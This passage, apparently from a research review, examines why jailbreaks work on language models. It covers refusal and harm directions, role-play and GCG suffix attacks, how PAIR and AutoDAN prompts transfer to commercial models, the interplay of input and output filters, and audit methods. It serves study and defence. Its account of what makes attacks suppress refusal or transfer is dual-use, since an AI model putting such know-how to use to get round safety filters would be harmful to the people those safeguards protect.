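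Changes to the activations could reverse the effect. The researchers added back the difference that role-play had removed just before the reply, and at the best settings the models refused every request. They computed and tested this change on the same requests, so the result is weak evidence about new ones. They tested later interventions on held-out requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the outputs of three attention heads with those recorded without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points (95% confidence interval 49.6 to 62.6), and replacing the outputs of random groups of heads did not have this effect.

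The reverse replacement, copying those heads' outputs from prompts with the scenario into prompts without it, had a smaller effect, raising harmful compliance by 20.5 points. The heads contribute to the jailbreak but don't account for all of it. Chowdhury and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't show that the heads work through the weaker signal measured earlier.

Their interventions can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Shifting activations towards the average measured without the scenario raised these refusals by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 points on Gemma, so the refusals that the shift restores may not be a selective response to harm.

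This mechanism resembles what Chua and colleagues found for persona jailbreaks, but not what they found for PAIR, possibly because these role-plays leave the request intact, while PAIR rewrites it and can also disguise the harm. Chowdhury and colleagues saw a similar pattern with automated prompts inspired by GUARD, a method that has several language models write role-play jailbreaks together. They did not test PAIR or TAP.

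### How many directions control refusal?

Separating harm from refusal also affects the dispute over the word "single" in the title of the 2024 paper. Wollschläger and colleagues had found whole cones of directions that control refusal. They searched for them by minimising three losses together:

total loss = a × L(removal) + b × L(addition) + c × L(side effects)

The removal loss is low if the model answers harmful requests after the direction is removed. The addition loss is low if adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless requests. The last loss is low if removing the direction leaves answers to harmless requests unchanged. The coefficients a, b and c weight the three losses. They wanted every direction in a cone to behave this way, and excluded negative amounts of the cone's basis directions because these could work against refusal.

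These losses do not distinguish between recognising harm and refusing. Zhao and colleagues' results on Llama-3 suggest that a direction could satisfy the addition loss by making a harmless request register as harmful. Some directions in a cone may therefore represent the recognition of harm, and others the decision to refuse. This is a conjecture, since neither team compared its directions with the other's.

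*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2026) considers a wider range of refusals, with 11 categories that include requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities, as well as harmful ones. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for inability or missing information. This helps explain an apparent conflict with Zhao and colleagues, who found that refusal directions were very similar across types of harm. On Qwen2, for example, the refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with those for other types of harm, compared with 0.6 for the same category's harmfulness direction.

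On Gemma-2 9B, adding any one of the 11 directions made the model refuse 92% to 100% of harmful requests and 93% to 100% of harmless ones. Rates this high make differences between the directions hard to see, although the researchers report a similar trade-off at weaker strengths. The refusals differed in style. One direction made the model emphasise that it wasn't human, while others led to moral objections or expressions of confusion.

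Removing the directions gave a different result. The table shows the share of refusals that ended in a test covering all the categories.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Computed from a mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Most directions computed from one category worked poorly across the whole set, but the mixed direction worked well. This is evidence against using a narrow set of requests to find the refusal direction. Because the mixed direction is still a single direction, the result also partly supports the claim that one direction can control most refusals.

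To find out why such different directions have similar effects, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break an activation into a few features from a large dictionary. They found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal and a larger number specific to particular topics or styles. Adding the average of ten refusal features to a model's activations reproduced the general effect of adding a refusal direction.

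A 2025 study by Yeo and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders and found separate features for harm and refusal. According to Zhao and colleagues, the harm features often correspond to dangerous words in the prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues cite the Yeo study as evidence that such features causally affect refusal. If harm features normally activate refusal features, disguising dangerous words would weaken both, while other jailbreaks could leave the harm features active but stop them from activating the refusal features.

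Models may also have backup refusal features. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* describes work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) on "hydra" features, which stay inactive until something suppresses earlier refusal features. A jailbreak that lowers activation along the usual refusal direction could therefore fail because it activates a backup. A researcher tracking only the usual direction would then record a suppressed signal even though the model still refuses.

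## Why attacks carry over to commercial models, and what outsiders cannot check

A refusal direction is a list of numbers specific to one model. Another model's list may have a different length, and even if the lengths match, the tenth number in one has no fixed relation to the tenth in the other. Nobody can therefore take the direction found in Vicuna and look for it in GPT-4. Yet suffixes made on Vicuna worked on several commercial chatbots in 2023, and many of PAIR's prompts worked on models they were not written for.

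Only the text of an attack passes from one model to another. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) in model A and (0, 1) in model B. A suffix that moves A's activation by (−5, 0) and B's by (0, −5) suppresses refusal equally in both, although the two movements look unrelated. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared direction, but the same text has to push each model's activation away from that model's own refusal direction, and why it would do so still needs explaining.

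*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared two kinds of attack on image classifiers. Attacks that altered the images worked nearly as well on other classifiers as on the one they were made for, while attacks that altered a classifier's internal activations rarely worked on others. Chat models may behave differently, but this result is a reason not to assume that a change in one network's activations has the same effect in another.

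### Three predictors of suffix transfer

Arditi and colleagues made 100 suffixes, each for a different request. They studied only one, which worked on a wide range of requests, because suffixes that transferred well were hard to find.

In October 2025, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues published a much larger study, which they later revised. They used four open models: Qwen2.5 3B, Llama-3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama-2 7B. For each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, they ran GCG 100 times per model, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then paired each suffix with the 99 requests it was not made for, giving 990,000 pairs per model, and used a judge model to determine which pairs worked.

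They tried to predict the outcome from three measurements. If a is the activation for the request alone, b is the activation with the suffix added, and r̂ is the refusal direction with length 1, then:

- refusal connectivity = r̂ · a
- suffix push = r̂ · a − r̂ · b
- orthogonal shift = the length of (b − a) after removing its part along r̂

Refusal connectivity measures how strongly the request activates refusal before anyone adds a suffix. The push is how much the suffix reduces that signal, and the orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation perpendicular to the refusal direction.

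Suppose r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and a suffix moves the activation from (5, 5) to (4, −1). Without the suffix, the projection onto r̂ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, which is the refusal connectivity. With the suffix, the projection is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.6, so the push is 7 − 1.6 = 5.4. Along (0.8, −0.6), the direction at right angles to r̂, the activation goes from 1 to 3.8, so the orthogonal shift is 2.8.

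For each model, Ball and Hasrati's team fitted a logistic regression that predicts the log-odds of success from all three measurements and their interactions. The regression also allows some requests to be easier, and some suffixes stronger, for reasons the measurements don't capture. Each coefficient in the table gives the change in log-odds when one measurement rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages.

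| | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained by all three | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

On Qwen, the coefficient for push is 3.05, so one more standard deviation of push multiplies the odds of success by about 21. In the fitted model, this raises the chance of success for a typical request and suffix from 2.9% to 39%. On Llama-3.2, the same increase in push raises the chance only from 0.14% to 0.41%. Push is the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, but a strong push doesn't make success likely on a model that suffixes rarely break.

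Part of Vicuna's large coefficient for refusal connectivity may reflect requests that needed no jailbreak. Vicuna answers some of the harmful requests without any suffix, and the regression covers all 100 requests, including these.

The study also includes optimised suffixes that fail, a control missing from the 2024 test. On each model, the three most successful suffixes considerably lowered the cosine similarity with the refusal direction, while the three least successful barely lowered it, so optimising a suffix is not enough to suppress the refusal signal.

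### What lies outside the direction

An account based only on the refusal direction cannot explain any effect of the orthogonal shift. If two suffixes move the model's activations equally far along the refusal direction, but the one with the larger orthogonal shift works more often, something other than the refusal direction must be responsible for the difference.

On Llama-2, the coefficient for the orthogonal shift fell from 2.54 on its own to −0.28 once the regression included the push. Suffixes that push hard also tend to cause a larger orthogonal shift, so most of the shift's apparent effect came from the push. The remaining effect is fairly small and differs in sign between models, which favours the direction account.

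However, the orthogonal shift measures only how far the activation moves perpendicular to the refusal direction, not where it ends up. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so two suffixes can produce the same shift but move the activation to entirely different places. If one suffix lowers a separate harmfulness signal and the other changes the language of the reply, the regression cannot distinguish them by this measurement. A small coefficient for the shift is therefore weak evidence that nothing outside the refusal direction matters. On Llama-3.2, the three measurements together left about 80% of the variation unexplained.

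The researchers also tested whether they could change transfer deliberately. When they altered GCG on Llama-3.2 to reward suffixes that pushed away from refusal, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but too large a reward lowered it below 1.4%. Rewarding the orthogonal shift instead raised the rate from 1.5% to 2.7%, or from 29 successes to 53 in 2,000 attempts. These gains are small and come from 20 requests, and choosing the best of six settings exaggerates them.

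In another experiment, Vicuna rephrased requests without changing their meaning. Versions that activated refusal more strongly were harder to jailbreak, as the regression predicts, but the correlation was only −0.18 on Llama-3.2 (about 3% of the variation) and −0.08 on Qwen.

### From one model to another

Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on the same model. Ball and Hasrati's team tested transfer between only one pair of models, Llama-3.2 and Qwen, and did not test any model behind an API.

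The push again predicted success for suffixes made on Llama-3.2 and tried on Qwen. Each additional standard deviation of push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8 (coefficient 1.34). Almost no suffix made on Qwen worked on Llama-3.2, so the regression found no significant predictors there. Suffixes transferred better from the model that is harder to jailbreak, much as PAIR's prompts transferred better from GPT-4 than from Vicuna.

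The push also has a practical limitation as a predictor for commercial models, because measuring it requires access to a model's activations. An outsider can measure it only on an open model and has to assume that the closed model reacts to the suffix in the same way. An explanation of transfer needs to justify that assumption.

Lin, He and colleagues (2024) had already tested a version of it in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, and kept the first two. In the plane formed by those two directions, they defined an "acceptance direction" that runs from the average activation for harmful requests to the average for harmless ones. It resembles the reversed refusal direction, although they computed it from the model's last layer. They then modified two attacks, GCG and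 AutoDAN, which normally try to make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The modified attacks instead try to move the activation as far as possible in the acceptance direction.

This raised GCG's success rate on the model under attack, from 41% to 69% for Llama-2 7B and from 26% to 62% for Llama-2 13B. AutoDAN gained little on most models and did worse on Gemma 7B. Lin and colleagues then took the prompts from 100 requests on Llama-2 7B and tried them on six other models. The table gives the number that worked.

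| New target | GCG, usual goal | GCG, acceptance direction | AutoDAN, usual goal | AutoDAN, acceptance direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 8 | 15 | 35 | 34 |
| Gemma 7B | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30 | 24 | 7 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The new goal made no clear difference to transfer. The largest gain was on Vicuna, where successes rose from 8 to 15, but this may only reflect GCG's greater success on Llama-2 7B. GCG had broken that model on 40 of the 100 requests with its usual goal and on 75 with the new one. If only those prompts could transfer, one in five did so with either goal. On GPT-3.5, successes fell by six in 100, which could be chance.

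Lin and colleagues conjecture that models understand harmfulness in different ways, so an acceptance direction computed on one model doesn't carry over to others. This is plausible but goes further than their results, since they could not compute the direction in GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The search may instead have fitted the suffixes too closely to one model, a problem Zou and colleagues suspected in 2023 that long searches cause. Other researchers have reported better transfer to closed models from attacks that suppress refusal, so Lin and colleagues' negative result may depend on their method.

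The suffixes from Llama-2 7B worked on 30% of requests to GPT-3.5 but on none to Llama-2 13B, which Meta trained in much the same way as the 7B model. Similarity between models is therefore not enough for suffixes to transfer. GPT-3.5 may have been an easy target for suffixes from any source.

### Similar models, similar weaknesses

Researchers can compare two models without matching their directions. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, did so by asking which prompts each model treats as alike. They gave 20 open models the same 10,000 harmless instructions and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each instruction in each model's activations. The similarity of two models is then:

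similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in either

If an instruction has 100 neighbours in each of two models and 50 of them are the same, the two sets contain 150 distinct neighbours, and the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. The measure does not depend on how each model arranges its coordinates. It uses no harmful text, so refusals cannot affect it directly.

The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model, took ten replies to each prompt and scored them with StrongREJECT. A prompt's strength on a model is its average score there. They then tested how well strength on one model predicted success on another. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that works on the second model was stronger on the first model than a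 randomly chosen prompt that fails on the second. A value of 0.5 means the prediction is no better than guessing.

Predictions were never poor between highly similar models, but they were also good for some dissimilar pairs, so similarity seems to favour transfer without being necessary for it. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But the measure concerns how prompts rank, not how many work. If only 20 prompts break the second model, and those were the strongest on the first, the prediction is excellent even though nearly every attack fails to transfer. That may be why the result looks more orderly than the failed transfers between Llama-2 models.

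Similar models often come from the same company and may share safety training. To separate the effect of similarity from that of shared safety training, Angell and colleagues trained three models to imitate the harmless replies of a model from another family. The only safety data they added were each model's own refusals. When Qwen2.5 14B imitated Gemma-2 27B, the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. In all three cases, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model became more successful on the model it had imitated.

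This is the best causal evidence that transfer depends on how models represent ordinary text. It also supports the earlier suspicion that attacks developed on Vicuna transfer well to GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations. The experiment has three limits. Imitation changes a model's style and habits as well as its representations, the gains in transfer did not closely follow the gains in similarity during training, and all three imitated models were open.

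Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw than the failure of safety training to generalise, but the results fit both explanations. Safety training has to generalise through the model's representations, so two models that represent text similarly may also have the same gaps in their refusals after training.

### Shared meaning and readable prompts

Chao and colleagues proposed that PAIR's prompts transfer because of their meaning. A cover story about a safety inspection means much the same to any model that can read it, whereas a gibberish string works only because of the details of a particular network. If they are right, readable prompts should transfer better than gibberish, as PAIR's did to GPT-4 and Gemini.

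Meaning and geometry overlap as explanations, because a model's geometry is how it encodes meaning. If two models both represent professional inquiries close together, both will tend to treat a request disguised as a professional inquiry like a real one. It would be more useful to ask how much of the transfer would remain if the wording changed but the meaning stayed the same.

Lin and colleagues have some evidence on this from AutoDAN, whose prompts are readable. They had a language model paraphrase the prompts before Llama-2 7B received them. Of 100 prompts, 11 worked in their original wording and one worked after paraphrasing. For GCG the number fell from 40 to one. The paraphrasing model may have softened some requests, and 11 prompts are few, but a jailbreak that depended only on its general meaning should have worked more often after paraphrasing. PAIR also succeeds less often against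 SmoothLLM, which changes a few characters in the prompt, and this too suggests that the exact wording matters.

Lin and colleagues also measured PAIR, including its failures, which most studies leave out. They calculated how far the average prompt moved from the centre of the harmful requests towards the centre of the harmless ones. The table converts their distances into percentages, with 0% at the harmful centre and 100% at the harmless centre.

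| Model | Plain requests | GCG, failed | GCG, succeeded | PAIR, failed | PAIR, succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 6% | 20% | 50% | 59% | 68% |
| Llama-2 13B | 1% | 17% | 53% | 55% | 59% |
| Llama-3 8B | 28% | 45% | 48% | 61% | 64% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 49% | 52% | 57% | 55% |

On every model, PAIR's failed prompts moved the activation further towards the harmless side than GCG's successful ones did. Rewriting a request as a story or an inquiry seems to shift the activation a long way whether or not the model then answers. Successful PAIR prompts moved it only slightly further than failed ones, except on Gemma, where they moved it less. The averages for successful PAIR prompts on the Llama models each come from 6 to 12 prompts, and Gemma separates harmful from harmless requests poorly to begin with.

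Yu and colleagues had earlier found that successful PAIR prompts shift activations against the refusal direction. If failed prompts shift them almost as far, much of that shift may come from rewriting the prompt and not from whatever makes an attack succeed or fail. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two teams measured different directions at different layers.

Shared meaning may also help explain why PAIR's prompts transfer to some models and not others. As expected from shared meaning, a cover story moved the activation towards the harmless side on all four models. Llama-2 still refused nearly all of these prompts, so its resistance doesn't seem to come from the cover story having no effect. It may refuse at a weaker signal of harm than other models do, or rely on a signal that the acceptance direction misses. Shared meaning could explain why the same words initially affect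 many models in similar ways, while differences in safety training would determine whether that effect is enough for the attack to succeed.

Nobody has tested this for commercial models. One way to test it would be to take PAIR prompts that worked on one model, paraphrase them carefully, and compare how often the originals and the paraphrases work on models of known similarity. If the prompts work because of their meaning, the paraphrases should transfer about as well as the originals.

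### What an API conceals

No research team appears to have published activations from a commercial model under GCG, PAIR or TAP. The closest work is a 2025 study by Ameisen and colleagues, cited by Angell and colleagues, which examined the mechanism behind one jailbreak in Claude. A single case can show that this kind of analysis is possible on a commercial model, but it provides little evidence about attacks that produce thousands of different prompts.

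Outsiders can still measure success rates. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two families under seven attacks from HarmBench. The DeepSeek models partly resisted automated attacks such as a transfer version of TAP but were more vulnerable to hand-written prompts, while GPT-4 Turbo was more consistent. Wu and colleagues attribute this consistency to stronger safety training. They may be right, but success rates alone can't establish that, because a filter around the model could produce the same pattern.

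Angell and colleagues recommend such filters, and give Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as an example. With one filter on the prompt and another on the reply, a jailbreak has to get through three stages:

success rate = share passing the input filter × share of those the model answers × share of those answers passing the output filter

An attack has a 5.4% success rate if 90% of its prompts pass the input filter, the model answers 60% of those, and 10% of the answers pass the output filter. The rate is also 5.4% if 30% of prompts pass the input filter, the model answers 20% of those, and 90% of the answers pass the output filter. In the first case, the attack is good at switching off refusal, but the output filter blocks most of the answers. In the second, the model itself refuses most of the prompts that reach it. The refusal direction is relevant only to the share of prompts the model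 answers, which someone who sees only the final replies can't isolate.

An output filter may reverse the usual relation between refusal suppression and attack success. A prompt that suppresses refusal completely may produce a detailed harmful answer that a classifier easily recognises and blocks, while a weaker prompt produces a hedged answer that passes. Outsiders also cannot assume that filters read only text, because a company can monitor its own model's activations. The empty replies in Franco's tests of Claude Fable 5 could have come from the model or from either kind of filter.

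### Models that reason before they reply

The studies of GCG and PAIR measured chat models that begin their answer right after the prompt. Many current models first write out a chain of reasoning, so they may decide whether to refuse, or change that decision, during the reasoning, after the last token of the input.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) looked for the point at which four open reasoning models decide to refuse, by stopping the reasoning after each sentence and having the model continue from there several times. If nearly all continuations from a sentence end in refusal, the decision has probably formed by then. For some prompts, two opening sentences with similar meanings led to entirely different outcomes. These patterns also carried over between models trained to imitate the same teacher, which fits the link between imitation and transfer.

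In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's written reasoning contributes to refusal. They changed the activations of a version of Llama 8B trained on output from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, to try to turn its refusals into answers.

| Reasoning during the test | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|
| Original reasoning kept | 39% |
| Reasoning removed | 70% |
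| New reasoning written with the activations changed | 94% |

The original reasoning, when left in place, kept the model refusing in many cases despite the changed activations. Almost every refusal disappeared once the model wrote new reasoning under the intervention. Yang and colleagues then stopped changing the activations but kept the new reasoning, and that text alone preserved 48% of the effect. The model's written reasoning can therefore lead it to comply as well as to refuse.

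An attack such as PAIR might also produce a prompt that leaves the refusal direction active at the end of the input but still succeeds because it leads the model to reason its way to an answer. A researcher who measured the direction only at the end of the input could not explain that success. A prompt might also suppress the direction at first but fail because the model recovers while reasoning.

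These results come from small open models, and reasoning does not always weaken how much the direction controls refusal. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that one direction can still be used to turn refusal on and off in Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. How closely commercial models resemble either case is unknown, and companies don't always show outsiders their models' full reasoning.

### What a developer or auditor could measure

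A developer, or an auditor with access to the model's internals, could answer most of these questions with existing methods. They would need plain harmful requests, the successful and failed PAIR prompts made from them, and harmless requests that the same attacker model has rewritten in the same style. Running all of these prompts with the filters off would show how the model itself responds, and recording each filter's output separately would show which stage stopped each attack.

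For every prompt, the auditor could record the harmfulness signal at the end of the user's text, the refusal signal at the end of the input, and both signals during the reasoning and the reply. The auditor could then repeat the restoration test, using the failed prompts and the harmless rewrites as the controls that Yu and colleagues lacked. In a reasoning model, the auditor would have to run this test twice, once with the reasoning held fixed and once with the model free to generate new reasoning.

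The auditor could measure how far each prompt pushes activations along the refusal direction in both an open model and the commercial one, and check whether the measurements agree before looking at any replies. If they agree and predict the outcomes, outsiders could have some confidence in measurements on open models. If only the measurements from the commercial model predict the outcomes, the refusal direction would explain the attack, but open models would be poor substitutes for the commercial one.

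A company could support these checks without releasing its weights. It could run the prompts itself and give the auditor the projections, the filters' verdicts and the replies, although the auditor would have to trust that the company had run them correctly. Angell and colleagues' measure of similarity would require even less disclosure, because the company could share a list of which harmless instructions are neighbours without revealing any activations. But if it published that list, attackers could also use it to find the open model that makes the best practice target.
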